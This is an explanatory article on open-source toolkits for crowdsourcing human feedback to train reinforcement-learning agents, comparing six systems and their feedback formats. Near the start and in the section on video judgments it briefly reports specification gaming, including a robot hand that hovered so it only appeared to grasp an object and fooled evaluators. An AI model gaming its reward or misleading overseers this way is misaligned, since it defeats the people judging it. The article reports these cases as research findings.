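# Open-source toolkits for collecting crowdsourced human feedback on reinforcement-learning agents

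## How agents learn from human judgments

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error to earn a high reward. Usually a programmer writes the reward as a formula. When nobody can write a good one, researchers can show people recordings of the agent, ask which behaviour is better, and fit a reward to the answers. This is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Several open-source toolkits collect this feedback by cutting recordings into clips, showing them to annotators and storing the answers as training data. *RLHF-Blender* (Metz, Lindner and colleagues, 2023) and *Uni-RLHF* (Yuan, Hao and colleagues, 2024) describe two of them.

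### A simulated walker and its reward

In one standard practice task, Gymnasium's *Walker2D*, the agent controls a flat, two-legged robot with seven body parts and six motorized joints. The robot's body, the ground and the simulated physics make up the environment. At each timestep the agent receives a state, 17 numbers that include the height of the torso and the angle and speed of each joint. It returns an action, six numbers that set the torque at each joint. The policy is the rule that turns states into actions. It is now almost always a neural network, and training changes that network. A full run lasts 1,000 timesteps, or eight simulated seconds. The sequence of states and actions in a run is a trajectory, and a short stretch of it is a segment.

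The hand-written reward gives the robot one point per timestep for staying upright, plus its forward speed in metres per second, minus 0.001 times the sum of the squared torques. Walking at two metres per second therefore earns about three points per timestep, and standing still earns one. The torque penalty never exceeds 0.006. No term measures the quality of the gait, so a limp and a clean stride at the same speed earn almost the same reward.

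Formulas like this can fail badly. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) collects around 60 cases in which an agent satisfied its objective as written but not as intended. A simulated robot meant to learn to walk hooked its legs together and slid along the ground, which a flaw in the simulator made possible. An agent rewarded for the height of the bottom face of a red Lego block flipped the block over instead of stacking it. A better learning algorithm doesn't solve the problem, since it may find an intricate loophole that a weaker one would have missed.

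### The loop

*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano et al., 2017) set out the procedure that the toolkits still follow.

The policy starts out random. For each query, the software takes two segments of about a second and a half from the policy's trajectories and shows them to a person as video clips. The person picks the better clip, or answers "tie" or "can't tell". In 2017 the instructions for the walker told annotators to look at the joint where the three limbs meet and choose the clip in which it moved further to the right. If the distances were about the same, they were to choose the clip in which the joint was higher.

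The software then stores the two segments with the answer, or drops the pair if the answer was "can't tell". It fits a reward model to the stored comparisons. This model is a network that takes a state and an action and returns one number. An ordinary reinforcement-learning algorithm trains the policy on those numbers instead of the hand-written formula. The improved policy produces new trajectories, the software draws new queries from them, and the cycle repeats. In practice, all these processes run at the same time.

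Christiano and colleagues found that the reward model learned more per clip but less per frame from longer clips. When clips were very short, people spent most of their time working out what they were looking at. The team therefore chose the shortest length at which viewing time increased linearly with clip length.

### From a comparison to a reward

Nobody tells the reward model what a single timestep is worth. It has only the outcomes of comparisons, and the link between the two is the Bradley-Terry model, a 1952 formula for ranking things from paired contests. Add up the predicted rewards over segment A to get R(A), and do the same for B. The probability that a person prefers A is then

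P(A over B) = exp(R(A)) / (exp(R(A)) + exp(R(B)))

Suppose the predicted rewards sum to 2.0 for A and 1.0 for B. Then P = 7.39 / (7.39 + 2.72) = 0.73. Sums of 12.0 and 11.0 would also give 0.73, because P depends only on the difference between the sums. Chess ratings similarly use the difference between two players' points to estimate the chance that one beats the other. The zero point of a learned reward is therefore arbitrary, so Christiano and colleagues rescaled the predictions before training a policy on them.

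To fit the model, the software compares this probability with what the person answered. It stores the answer as two numbers, y(A) and y(B), which add up to one, and computes the cross-entropy loss:

loss = −[ y(A) · ln P(A over B) + y(B) · ln P(B over A) ]

With P at 0.73, the possible answers give these losses:

| Answer | y(A), y(B) | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| A is better | 1, 0 | 0.31 |
| Equal | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.81 |
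| B is better | 0, 1 | 1.31 |

Training adjusts the network to lower the total loss over all stored comparisons. An answer of "A is better" raises segment A's predicted total reward relative to B's. An answer of "equal" brings the two totals closer together, and the loss for a tie reaches its minimum of 0.69 when they match. Because ties provide information, the software keeps them and discards only "can't tell" answers.

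When the predicted gap is large, the formula alone gives a contrary answer a probability close to zero, so one careless answer from an annotator produces an enormous loss. Christiano and colleagues therefore assumed that a person answers at random 10% of the time. This caps the predicted probability at 0.95 and the loss from a single wrong answer at about 3.0.

### What the 2017 experiments found

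Christiano and colleagues tested the loop on eight simulated robotics tasks and seven Atari games. They hid the real reward from the agent and used it only to score the result. With 700 human comparisons, the agent performed nearly as well on the robotics tasks as one trained on the real reward. The Atari experiments used 5,500 comparisons and had more mixed results. In Qbert, the agent never cleared the first level, perhaps because short clips of the game are confusing. In the driving game Enduro, it beat the same algorithm trained on the game's own score because annotators rewarded any progress towards passing a car. Contractors answered a query in three to five seconds on average, and each experiment took between 30 minutes and 5 hours of human time. Five hours at the US minimum wage cost roughly $36, compared with about $25 for computing.

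The method also taught agents behaviours that had no existing reward function. A one-legged robot learned to do backflips from 900 queries, which took less than an hour of a person's time. According to OpenAI's own account, *Learning from human preferences* (2017), the policy accumulated about 70 hours of simulated experience in the meantime. OpenAI's researchers also spent two hours writing a backflip reward by hand, but the resulting flip was less elegant.

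These results are weaker evidence about lay annotators than they seem. Each human-feedback curve comes from a single run. One author labelled two of the eight robotics tasks, and the authors gave all the feedback for the backflip and other new behaviours.

### Online and offline collection

In the 2017 loop, people judge an agent while it is still training, which is called online collection. Christiano and colleagues also tested taking all the comparisons from the start of training, which worked poorly. The reward model captured only part of the true reward because the policy soon reached situations that no comparison covered. In Pong, some agents learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, and kept repeating the same rally.

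In offline collection, people judge a fixed set of recorded trajectories, and in current research the agent usually learns from the same recordings. Luu, Kim and colleagues (2026) follow the usual procedure in *Video-Based Optimal Transport for Feedback-Efficient Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*. They fit a reward model, use it to label every timestep of the recorded dataset with a predicted reward, and learn a policy from that dataset without further exploration. Offline collection is also far easier to organize. Online collection needs annotators to be available while the agent trains, and the agent and reward model must stay synchronized, which is why Metz and colleagues prefer the offline mode. The drawback of offline collection is that nobody judges the final policy's behaviour until training is over.

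### Scripted teachers

Much of the research that followed replaced people with a scripted teacher, a program that answers queries using the environment's own reward. For the walker, it adds up the hand-written formula over each segment and picks the segment with the higher total. Christiano and colleagues had already compared human answers with scripted ones. On the robotics tasks, human answers ranged from half as efficient as scripted ones to equally efficient, except on a four-legged robot, where they did better. On most Atari games, human labels often did about as well as 40% fewer scripted labels.

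Lee, Smith and colleagues (2021) built the *B-Pref* benchmark on this technique, with two locomotion tasks (one of them a walker) and two robot-arm tasks. They called real human input "prohibitive" for this purpose, and a simple calculation supports them. They ran each experiment ten times, so a budget of 2,000 queries would require 20,000 answers. At the pace of the 2017 contractors, testing one variant of one algorithm on one task would take 17 to 28 hours of watching clips. With real people, it is also impossible to score the trained agent against the person's reward function, because nobody has access to it.

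A teacher that never errs is unrealistic, as Lee and colleagues acknowledged, so they added five imperfect ones, each with a single departure from the ideal:

- The stochastic teacher draws its answers from the Bradley-Terry formula. With true totals of 2.0 and 1.0, it picks the worse segment 27% of the time.
- The mistake teacher flips one answer in ten.
- The myopic teacher gives more weight to the end of a clip. A timestep ten steps before the end counts for about a third of the last one.
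- The skip teacher discards a query if neither segment reaches a minimum total.
- The equal teacher declares a tie if the totals are close.

Lee and colleagues tested two leading algorithms with all six teachers. Both algorithms did fairly well when the labels were correct, but often did poorly with the mistake and stochastic teachers. Skips and ties did not hurt performance in this way, and on a four-legged walking task they helped more than perfect answers did.

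B-Pref let researchers compare algorithms in days without paying annotators. In 2026, Luu and colleagues still described scripted teachers as common practice. *Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics* (2026) adapts B-Pref's imperfect teachers to a setting in which the user approves or rejects a single segment.

### What scripted teachers leave out

All six teachers judge by the hand-written reward, with errors added. If people want something the formula does not measure, no setting of the error rate will reproduce their answers. *Learning Acrobatic Flight from Preferences* (Merk, Geles and colleagues, 2025) compared a reward formula with human judgments of a drone learning to fly loops. The annotator had designed the formula, but their choices matched it on only 561 of 924 pairs, excluding ties. That is 60.7%, where chance would give 50%. The mistake teacher matches its formula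 nine times in ten. Merk and colleagues attribute the gap to smoothness, timing and visual impression, which a formula captures badly. Because the figure comes from one annotator and one manoeuvre, it cannot fully show whether the formula was poor or the annotator was inconsistent. It is consistent with an earlier finding by Kim and colleagues, cited by Yuan and colleagues, that scripted labels often disagree with those of human experts.

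Experiments with a scripted teacher leave out disagreement between people, because the teacher simulates only one set of preferences. The main experiments in *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026) use only a perfect scripted teacher. A further test uses labels from a crowd of annotators, and the paper suggests that the labels may contain several conflicting preferences, which its algorithms have difficulty capturing. It leaves the case of many annotators to future work.

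A scripted teacher also doesn't get tired, and it answers the seven-hundredth query by the same rule as the first. *Pref-GUIDE* (2025) names inconsistency over time as one of two main difficulties with the scores people give an agent live. Metz and colleagues list mental effort and the stage of training among the factors that may affect the quality of an answer. Neither work separates fatigue from other causes of drift, such as an annotator expecting more as the agent improves.

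Unlike programs, people need instructions to label segments, and they can misread them. The four-legged robot of 2017 did better with human labels apparently because the instructions told people to prefer a robot that stood upright. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) tested the effect of instruction directly by teaching people a particular way of judging segments before they labelled any. Teaching them to judge how far the actions fell short of the best available ones led to better learned rewards than no such teaching. Teaching them to judge by the sum of rewards, as the Bradley-Terry formula above assumes, worked comparatively poorly. People also bring their own assumptions. A human study in *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (2025) found that beliefs about what the agent can do influence which segment a person prefers.

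Human evaluators judge an agent from video, whereas a scripted teacher can use the simulator's numerical data. Torque isn't visible in video, so Christiano and colleagues removed the torque penalties from their robotics tasks. In another of their experiments, a robot hand learned to hover between the camera and an object so that it only appeared to be grasping the object. OpenAI fixed this by drawing thick white lines into the scene to help evaluators judge depth.

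### The work of asking people

Testing any of this requires human labels, and for years each laboratory had to build its own system for collecting them. In 2017 the contractors signed up for slots in a spreadsheet and opened web addresses that the researchers sent them. Sometimes the server ran out of clips, and they had to wait a minute and reload the page. Some labelled faster than others, and one deviated from the schedule, which caused a visible irregularity in the hopping robot's learning curve.

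OpenAI later released a cleaned-up version of its system as RL-Teacher. It contained a reward predictor, an example agent and a web page for giving feedback, and had fewer than 1,000 lines of code excluding the agents. Users still had to set up the web server and find the annotators. Other groups published tools, but according to Yuan and colleagues these suited only small-scale labelling by individuals and specific types of feedback. Metz and colleagues found no readily available tool for collecting several types of feedback at once. A laboratory that wanted a scripted teacher therefore only had to download B-Pref, but one that wanted to put 700 questions about a walking robot to a dozen strangers had to turn its simulator's states into video, write the labelling page, set up a database that several people could use at the same time, and recruit and instruct the annotators.

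## The toolkits and their parts

Six open-source systems supply these parts ready-made: RL-Teacher, HIPPO Gym, RLHF-Blender, Uni-RLHF, SHARPIE and THEMIS. All of them show a participant an agent's behaviour on screen and return the response to a training program. The participant's task ranges from choosing the better of two clips to playing a game alongside the agent. Uni-RLHF stays close to the 2017 loop, so following one comparison through it gives a good idea of how such a system works.

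### One comparison in Uni-RLHF

Suppose a laboratory has recordings of the simulated walker and wants strangers to compare segments of them. In the design that Yuan and colleagues describe, a comparison goes through these steps:

1. The dataset interface loads the recordings.
2. The query sampler picks two segments, at random or by a rule that favours informative pairs.
3. The interface renders both segments as images, and a web page shows them to an annotator with a description of the task. The server behind the page runs on Flask, a Python library, and the page itself on Vue, a JavaScript framework.
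4. The annotator selects the better segment or marks the two as equal.
5. The feedback translator converts the selection into the two numbers that the loss function needs, such as (1, 0) for "the first is better", and attaches them to the query.
6. A shared database, typically SQL, stores the result. Many annotators can write to it at once without getting in each other's way.
7. A training program reads the stored comparisons and fits a reward model to them.

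The annotation platform covers the first six steps. Yuan and colleagues released the training code as a separate package, so a laboratory can collect labels with Uni-RLHF and train on them with its own software, or skip annotation and download the existing labels.

Uni-RLHF also has an online mode, in which the software periodically takes segments from the agent's replay buffer (its stored past experience) and renders them with a built-in function. The agent and the reward model train asynchronously, so the agent can keep training while an annotator decides.

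### What a new environment requires

A researcher adds a new dataset to Uni-RLHF by writing three functions. `load_datasets` reads the recordings, `sample` draws segments from them, and `visualize` turns a segment into something a person can watch. Yuan and colleagues list 59 tasks the platform supports, including simulated robots, mazes, 26 Atari games and three driving scenarios.

For a simulated robot, `visualize` is likely to be the hardest of the three, because the recording contains numbers and no pictures. Chouliaras, Connolly and Chatzopoulos (2026) explain in *Themis* how their toolkit, THEMIS, produces the pictures. It keeps a second copy of the simulator, sets the copy to the first state of the segment, replays the recorded actions and captures the frames. Replaying works only if the simulator is deterministic, meaning that the same action in the same state always has the same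 result. Otherwise the program has to set the copy to each recorded state in turn. Both methods require setting the simulator's internal state from outside, which not every simulator allows.

The researcher also has to write the task description, which no toolkit can supply. Its wording can change the result, as it apparently did for the four-legged robot in 2017.

### The first web tools

RL-Teacher, which OpenAI released in 2017, handles only comparisons. Its reward predictor can attach to any agent, and OpenAI shipped it with three learning algorithms already connected. One command starts an experiment. In OpenAI's example, the command set the task to Reacher and the number of labels to collect before the main training to 175.

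Installation took more effort. According to the *rl-teacher* README, users need Python 3.5 and a licence for MuJoCo, the physics simulator that runs the walker. They also need a Google Cloud account to store the clips, and they have to install extra software by hand to render video on a Linux server without a screen.

The README describes RL-Teacher as an implementation of the full system from the 2017 paper by Christiano and colleagues. The evidence that it works with real people therefore comes from that paper's experiments.

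HIPPO Gym followed a few years later. It lets a participant watch the agent play in a browser and intervene as it goes (Taylor, Nissen and colleagues, 2021, *Improving Reinforcement Learning with Human Assistance*). Participants can press "good" or "bad", take over the controls to demonstrate a better way, click on the place where the agent made a mistake, or slow the game down. The code includes two example algorithms, TAMER and COACH, which learn from a stream of good and bad signals and don't need pairs of clips.

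Taylor and colleagues wanted researchers to be able to run such a study without knowing web programming. They split the system into a web page, a server that connects the page to the agent, and a cloud set-up. Normally a researcher edits only the server code, because the server sends the page a message specifying which buttons to display. When a participant fills in the consent form, the cloud starts a server for that person alone and deletes it when the session ends, so the laboratory pays nothing while nobody is taking part. Researchers can recruit participants by email or through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs.

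Taylor and colleagues base their case partly on earlier results. In one, an algorithm of their own used three minutes of human demonstration to save seven hours of learning time in a simulated soccer game. In another, people without a robotics background interacted with a robot differently enough from roboticists to change how well some algorithms performed. An algorithm that works for members of an AI laboratory may therefore fail with the public. HIPPO Gym was meant to make it easy to test this with hundreds or thousands of users, but the 2021 article doesn't report a study that used it.

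### Feedback as the object of study

RLHF-Blender has much the same parts as Uni-RLHF: a web page, a sampler, a translator and a connection to a reward model. However, Metz and colleagues designed it mainly to study how people give feedback.

The experimenter can switch each element of the page on or off. Participants give ratings with a slider, rank episodes by dragging them into order, and mark the important parts of an image with a brush. To correct an agent, they pick a moment in a trajectory and enter a better action. Metz and colleagues illustrate this with an agent that makes an unnecessary turn in a grid world, where the user selects that point and suggests another move. The experimenter could show one group of participants only the ranking tool and another group all the tools, then compare their answers.

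RLHF-Blender logs interactions in detail to support such comparisons. Each piece of feedback carries a timestamp and a user ID, and the software writes separate files or tables for each experiment, so a researcher can follow one anonymous participant through a session. For the reward model, Metz and colleagues use the reward networks from *imitation*, an existing library of learning algorithms.

One of the planned experiments shows what the logs are for. The Bradley-Terry formula has a common variant with an extra number, β, which stands for how reliably a person picks the better option:

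P(A over B) = exp(β · R(A)) / (exp(β · R(A)) + exp(β · R(B)))

The two segments from before have totals of 2.0 and 1.0. If β is 1, the person prefers A with probability 0.73, as in the original formula. The probability rises to 0.95 if β is 3 and falls to 0.5 if β is 0. According to Metz and colleagues, most researchers assume a value for β. A better method, which they take from Ghosal and colleagues, starts with a calibration phase in which people give feedback on a task whose true reward is known, and the researcher fits β to their answers.

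Metz and colleagues suspect that one calibration is not enough, because β may depend on the type of feedback, the task and how far training has progressed. They propose treating β as a weighted sum of such factors and repeating the calibration during the experiment, for example by inserting segments with a known reward or by asking about the same segment twice. They concede that measuring every factor separately is generally infeasible, because isolating the effect of one requires averaging over all the others, and the number of combinations grows quickly.

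Metz and colleagues wrote in their paper that the system was still under development and that they had not yet fully evaluated it in a realistic setting, such as a large user study.

### The disagreement over RLHF-Blender

Yuan and colleagues criticize RLHF-Blender for not scaling to more environments and for not having been evaluated in a user study. They were right about the user study, as Metz and colleagues had already acknowledged. The scaling criticism takes up half a sentence in a survey of earlier tools, but it has some support in the RLHF-Blender paper, which notes that demonstrations generally require an interface made for the particular environment and that other researchers might need to make substantial modifications.

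RLHF-Blender is meant for studying questions such as whether ratings are more reliable than comparisons. A researcher can do that on a single task, but needs several groups of participants and a detailed record of their answers. Yuan and colleagues, by contrast, needed labels for many tasks at once because they wanted to publish datasets that others could train on.

The two aims also call for different treatment of bad answers. Yuan and colleagues filtered their crowd labels in two rounds to remove as much noise as possible. Someone estimating β needs to measure that noise, and a filtered dataset would make people look more reliable than they are. A laboratory could adapt either toolkit to the other purpose if it kept the raw answers from the start.

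### Participants who act alongside the agent

SHARPIE differs most from the 2017 loop. Aydın, Godin-Dubois and colleagues (2025) object that existing feedback platforms can only elicit feedback for training. They want to study people and agents working together, including several of each at once. Their paper lists eight intended uses. In one, a person and a learning agent hand control of a car back and forth. In another, two villages and a dam operator have to agree on how much water an agent should release. The list also includes ordinary reward annotation, and the web page has a module for ranking trajectories.

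The 2025 paper is mostly a plan. A 2026 manuscript of *SHARPIE*, submitted to the Reinforcement Learning Conference under double-blind review, reports the first tests. Its authors rebuilt the human side of four published experiments and counted the code they needed to connect each one:

| Experiment | What the person does | Lines of code |
|---|---|---|
| SayCan | Types instructions to a robot that moves objects on a table | 17 |
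| DAgger | Supplies the right action in states that an agent has reached in *Super Mario Bros.* | 65 |
| Overcooked | Cooks with an agent in a shared kitchen | 29 |
| TAMER | Rewards or punishes an agent that drives a car up a hill | 31 |

Each experiment also needed five or six database entries. The counts leave out the simulator and the agent's training code, so they measure the work of connecting an existing environment, which is little if the environment follows the Gymnasium conventions. The replications show that messages, actions and rewards reach the right place, but they don't reproduce the original findings. That would require participants and, for Overcooked, the original agents, which depend on outdated code.

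The manuscript also advertises integration with crowd-work platforms. The database has fields for a consent form, demographic details, an outside identifier for each participant and the date on which someone withdrew. It also records the state, action and reward at every timestep. The reported tests involve no crowd workers, however. For the load tests, the authors simulated up to 250 participants who all acted in the same dummy environment, with a target of 30 frames per second:

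| Simulated participants | Frames per second | Median delay (ms) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 32.5 | 20 |
| 50 | 29.7 | 20 |
| 100 | 23.0 | 28 |
| 250 | 10.6 | 69 |

In the measurements, performance stays close to the target up to roughly 50 participants, although the text of the manuscript says 100. The headline claim of a delay within 0.21 seconds for participants far apart comes from an emulated worldwide connection, on which the frame rate dropped to 4.6 frames per second. That is too slow for cooking together in real time, and the manuscript recommends less time-critical experiments at such distances. Sharing one environment is a demanding test, though, and a study that gives each participant their own can spread over several servers. The frame rate hardly matters for comparisons of recorded clips, because the software can render them before anyone watches.

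### Explanations and a thousand bots

THEMIS again uses comparisons, but adds explanations. Chouliaras and colleagues argue that people might give better feedback if they could see why an agent acted as it did. THEMIS can show a second clip below each original, overlaid with a saliency map that highlights the parts of the image that most influenced the agent. It includes three explanation methods, and researchers can add others.

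A researcher selects one of more than 200 environments by entering its name in a configuration file. The training program then cuts segments, renders them as clips and uploads the clips to cloud storage. Participants log in to a separate web platform to compare them. The researcher uses the same platform to set when each batch is released, how many answers one person may give and how many people see each pair. Once everyone has finished, the platform returns the answers to the training program and deletes its own copy. A researcher who wants to study individual annotators, as Metz and colleagues do, would have to save the details before the platform deletes them.

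Chouliaras and colleagues tested the two halves of the system separately, and neither test involved human participants.

For the training half, Chouliaras and colleagues used scripted teachers on Pong, Ms. Pac-Man and Breakout that always preferred the segment with the higher game score. Agents trained on the resulting reward models did about as well as agents trained on the score itself, and sometimes better in Ms. Pac-Man and Breakout. They suggest that the reward model helps by giving a signal at regular intervals, whereas the game awards points only occasionally. In Ms. Pac-Man, performance fell sharply several times, always after the software had retrained the reward model. The experiment shows that the code can recover a known reward from perfect answers.

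A scripted teacher cannot show whether explanations help, because it adds up points and does not use the saliency maps. Turning explanations on therefore could not have changed the results, and Chouliaras and colleagues report no difference apart from longer running times.

A load-testing service created up to 1,000 bots that logged in to the web platform from two American states, watched clips and gave scripted answers. The server was a desktop computer with a six-core processor in the authors' laboratory in Dublin. Responses were slow in the first minute, when all the bots arrived and the system was still starting more copies of itself. At peak load, the median response time stayed under 0.1 seconds. Renting a comparable machine would cost 15 to 18 US cents an hour.

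This is a good result for the server, which has more capacity than most experiments could use. At the pace of the 2017 contractors, 1,000 people would produce the 5,500 comparisons of an Atari experiment in less than half a minute. The result can't be used to judge the feedback, because a bot submits its answer whether or not a person could understand the clip.

Chouliaras and colleagues also claim that no other public framework combines explanations with human feedback. Their comparison covers five earlier systems but omits RLHF-Blender, Uni-RLHF, HIPPO Gym and SHARPIE. RLHF-Blender's page has room for explanations, and in 2023 Metz and colleagues proposed experiments on the effect of explanations. THEMIS adds working explanation methods, so researchers don't have to write their own.

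### The six systems compared

| Toolkit | Feedback | Environments | Online or offline | Recruitment | Licence and code | Tested with real people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RL-Teacher (2017) | Comparisons | MuJoCo robots; Atari through an extension | Online | Left to the researcher | No licence in the README; last commit around 2023 | Yes, in the 2017 experiments |
| HIPPO Gym (2021) | Good/bad signals, demonstrations, clicks | OpenAI Gym, mainly with discrete actions | Mainly online | Email or Mechanical Turk | Apache 2.0; version 2.0 in pre-release | No study in the 2021 article |
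| RLHF-Blender (2023) | Ratings, rankings, corrections, demonstrations, highlighting | Modular; shown with a grid world | Both, preferably offline | Left to the researcher | Open source; under development in 2023 | No large study in the 2023 paper |
| Uni-RLHF (2024) | Comparisons (overall or by attribute), ratings, boxes, key moments | Robots, mazes, Atari, driving, grid worlds | Both | Crowd workers | Open source; two commits | Yes, by crowd workers |
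| SHARPIE (2025) | Rewards, actions, messages, rankings | Anything that follows Gymnasium | Mainly online | Crowd-work platforms | Open source; under development in 2025 | No, simulated participants |
| THEMIS (2026) | Comparisons | More than 200, including Atari and MuJoCo | Online, in batches | Participants log in to its own platform | Open source; published in 2026 | No, scripted teachers and bots |

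Only Uni-RLHF and RL-Teacher have substantial human data behind them, and RL-Teacher's data predate its public release. The other four papers show that the software runs, which is a reasonable goal for a software paper, but they don't show whether strangers understand the pages or give good answers.

### Whether the code still works

*rl-teacher by nottombrown*, a 2026 listing on the repository-tracking site SourcePulse, classes RL-Teacher as inactive, with the last commit three years earlier. The README names no licence, so the terms for reusing the code are also unclear. Today RL-Teacher is mainly useful as a short, readable example.

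The repository for Uni-RLHF's annotation platform, *Uni-RLHF-Platform*, shows only two commits, which suggests that its developers wrote the code elsewhere and uploaded it when it was finished. Anyone who wants changes may have to make them in a copy. At least one person has done so, in a separate version that credits contributions by Thomas Frank.

HIPPO Gym has changed more. The package index Libraries.io lists *hippogym* under the Apache 2.0 licence, which permits commercial reuse, and PyPI, the Python package index, marks *HippoGym* as a pre-release that may be unstable. The laboratory has also redesigned how the web page connects to the agent. As Nissen, Wang and colleagues explain in the *HIPPO Gym* README, Amazon's cloud holds each agent's connection until a browser arrives, then pairs the browser with the most recent connection. If two people start at nearly the same time, one can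 end up in the other's session. They advise users to start the agent just before the page loads, and to refresh the page if something goes wrong. This workaround is manageable for a student who runs one participant at a time, but a study with hundreds of strangers would need a proper fix.

THEMIS is too new to be outdated, but it depends on several outside companies. A laboratory needs accounts with separate services for network access, user logins, clip storage and email notifications before the first participant can log in. If one of these services changes its terms or interface, somebody has to update the code.

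## A common format for different kinds of feedback

RL-Teacher and THEMIS only have to store which of two clips a person preferred. Uni-RLHF and RLHF-Blender accept several kinds of judgment, so each needs a feedback encoding, a data format that can hold all of them and that a training program can read. The two teams worked at about the same time and chose to keep different information.

Two clips of the simulated walker serve as examples. In clip A, the walker moves fast, but its left leg drags the right one and the walker is about to fall. In clip B, it walks slowly and steadily.

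### Five record types in Uni-RLHF

Yuan and colleagues define a separate record for each of five feedback types:

| Type | What the annotator does | Stored form | What it trains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparative | Picks the better of two segments, or "equal" | Both segments and (1, 0), (0, 1) or (0.5, 0.5) | A reward model |
| Attribute | Picks the segment that shows more of each listed attribute | Both segments and one such pair of numbers per attribute | A model of attribute strength, then a reward model |
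| Evaluative | Grades one segment | The segment and a whole number from 0 to n − 1, where n is the number of grades | A reward model |
| Visual | Marks the objects that matter in an image | The segment and the corner coordinates of each box | A saliency predictor that feeds the policy |
| Keypoint | Marks the decisive moments | The segment and a list of timesteps | A keypoint predictor that feeds the policy |

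Comparisons train the reward model through the Bradley-Terry formula. The two stored numbers can also express a weak preference, such as (0.75, 0.25) for "slightly better", without changing the loss function. For this label, the loss is lowest when the predicted probability is 0.75, which corresponds to a gap of 1.1 between the two predicted totals. With (1, 0), a larger gap always lowers the loss.

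Attribute feedback takes more steps. For the walker, annotators compare two clips on speed, stride, leg preference, torso height and humanness. For each attribute, they record which clip shows more of it, even when more is not better. Under the instructions, for example, a robot whose left leg drags the right one has a "stronger" leg preference than one that walks normally. If clip A shows the dragging robot moving faster and clip B shows the normal walk, annotators would choose A for speed and leg preference, and B for humanness.

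The software uses these answers to train a model that gives every segment a strength between 0 and 1 for each attribute. The researcher then chooses target strengths, and a program labels the segment closer to the target as better. Suppose the model gives segment A 0.8 for speed and 0.2 for humanness, and segment B 0.4 and 0.9. If the target is 0.5 for speed and 1.0 for humanness, A is 0.85 away from it and B only 0.14, so the program labels B as better. If the target is 1.0 for speed and 0.2 for humanness, the distances are 0.20 and 0.92, so it labels A as better. The reward model learns from these generated labels and takes the target as an extra input, so one round of human answers can train walkers with different styles.

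Visual and keypoint feedback don't train a reward model. For visual feedback, an object detector draws boxes around everything it finds in an Atari image, such as a key, monsters and ladders, and the annotator deselects whatever is irrelevant. A network learns to predict a map of the important areas, which the policy receives along with the image. Yuan and colleagues attach the boxes to a whole segment in the main text of their paper but to a single state in the appendix. The difference matters for storage because objects move and a box may fit only one frame.

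For keypoints, the annotator might mark the moments when an agent in a maze picks up a key and opens a door. A network learns to predict the nearest marked state from the current state, and the policy uses the prediction as an intermediate goal.

### Six dimensions in RLHF-Blender

Metz and colleagues didn't start from a list of types. They looked for properties that could describe any feedback and settled on six:

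- Granularity is the amount of behaviour that the feedback covers: one state, a segment, a whole episode or everything the agent does.
- Feedback is observed if it concerns behaviour that the person watched, and generated if the person supplied new behaviour.
- It is absolute if it concerns one target, like a grade, and relative if it orders several, like a ranking.
- It applies either to an instance, meaning particular states and actions, or to a feature, such as the angle of the torso.
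- The intent may be to evaluate, to instruct or to describe. Some feedback, such as an involuntary frown, has no intent behind it.
- Explicit feedback is deliberate input, like a button press. Implicit feedback includes gaze and facial expressions.

They then wrote the encoding as an abstract grammar, a set of rules for what a valid record may contain. In slightly simplified form, with a vertical bar for "or", it reads:

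```
feedback    → target(s), level, information, metadata
target      → episode | state | segment | all
level       → instance | feature
information → evaluation | instruction | description | none
evaluation  → score
instruction → policy | action
description → mask | state, annotation
metadata    → timestamp, user ID, ...
```

A comparison and a rating have the same four parts and differ mainly in the number of targets. Metz and colleagues concede that no universal format can store the raw input from every type of implicit feedback. For example, another program must first turn a gaze recording into a score, which the record can then store with an estimate of its quality.

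The appendix to their paper contains an example of the format in Python. Its records refer to states and actions instead of copying them, using the name of the environment, the number of steps the agent had trained for, the episode number, and the first and last timesteps. A researcher can therefore look up how skilled the agent was when a person judged it, which Metz and colleagues suspect affects the answers. However, nobody can use the labels without the original recordings.

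Metz and colleagues show how five types of feedback fit the grammar: ratings, comparisons, corrections, demonstrations and descriptions. A correction improves on something the agent did, while a demonstration is behaviour the person produces from scratch. A description is about features, such as a highlighted part of the image or a desirable goal state.

### One clip in both formats

Suppose clip A covers timesteps 400 to 599 of a trajectory, and an annotator dislikes it. The two toolkits could store the reaction in these ways:

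| Reaction | Uni-RLHF | RLHF-Blender |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison: B is better than A | Segments A and B; (0, 1) | Targets: segments A and B. Observed, relative, instance, evaluative. Ranks: 1 for A, 2 for B |
| Rating: A is bad | Segment A; 0 | Target: segment A. Observed, absolute, instance, evaluative. Score: 0 |
| Correction: bring the right leg forward at timestep 520 | No record type | Target: the state at timestep 520. Generated, absolute, instance, instructive. Action: six torques |

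All three reactions are explicit. Calling the correction "generated" is debatable, since the person supplies only the action and the state comes from the agent.

None of Uni-RLHF's five feedback types can record the correction. Four record a judgment or a mark on existing behaviour, and the fifth, a keypoint, could show that timestep 520 matters but not which action would have been better. Demonstrations can't be recorded either, for the same reason.

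RLHF-Blender can record the correction, but people would struggle to give one because they don't think of a step as six torques. Metz and colleagues warn that people may be unable to demonstrate behaviour in continuous-control tasks like this one. Corrections are much easier in their grid world, where the person chooses from a few moves. *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (Metz, Geiszl and colleagues, 2025) includes the walker among its test tasks, but takes the corrections from trained expert agents instead of people.

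Metz and colleagues' training method also suggests a way round the gap in Uni-RLHF. They turn each correction into a comparison in which the corrected segment is preferred to the original. For demonstrations, the demonstrated segment is preferred to a segment of random behaviour. A laboratory could do the same with Uni-RLHF by running the simulator from timestep 520 with the better actions, adding the result to the recordings as segment A′, and storing A and A′ with the label (0, 1). The reward model would learn from this pair as from any other comparison, but the record would not show that A′ came from a correction. Metz and colleagues wanted to keep that information because generated behaviour doesn't come from the same policy as the rest of the data, and a reward model may need to treat it differently.

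In the other direction, RLHF-Blender can store Uni-RLHF's boxes as masks and its keypoints as annotated states. Attributes are harder to fit because the Python example treats features as parts of what the agent observes, and humanness isn't among the 17 numbers the walker observes.

### From a rating to a reward

The Bradley-Terry formula needs two segments, so a rating of one segment requires a different loss function. Yuan and colleagues use the method from *Rating-Based Reinforcement Learning* (White, Wu and colleagues, 2023).

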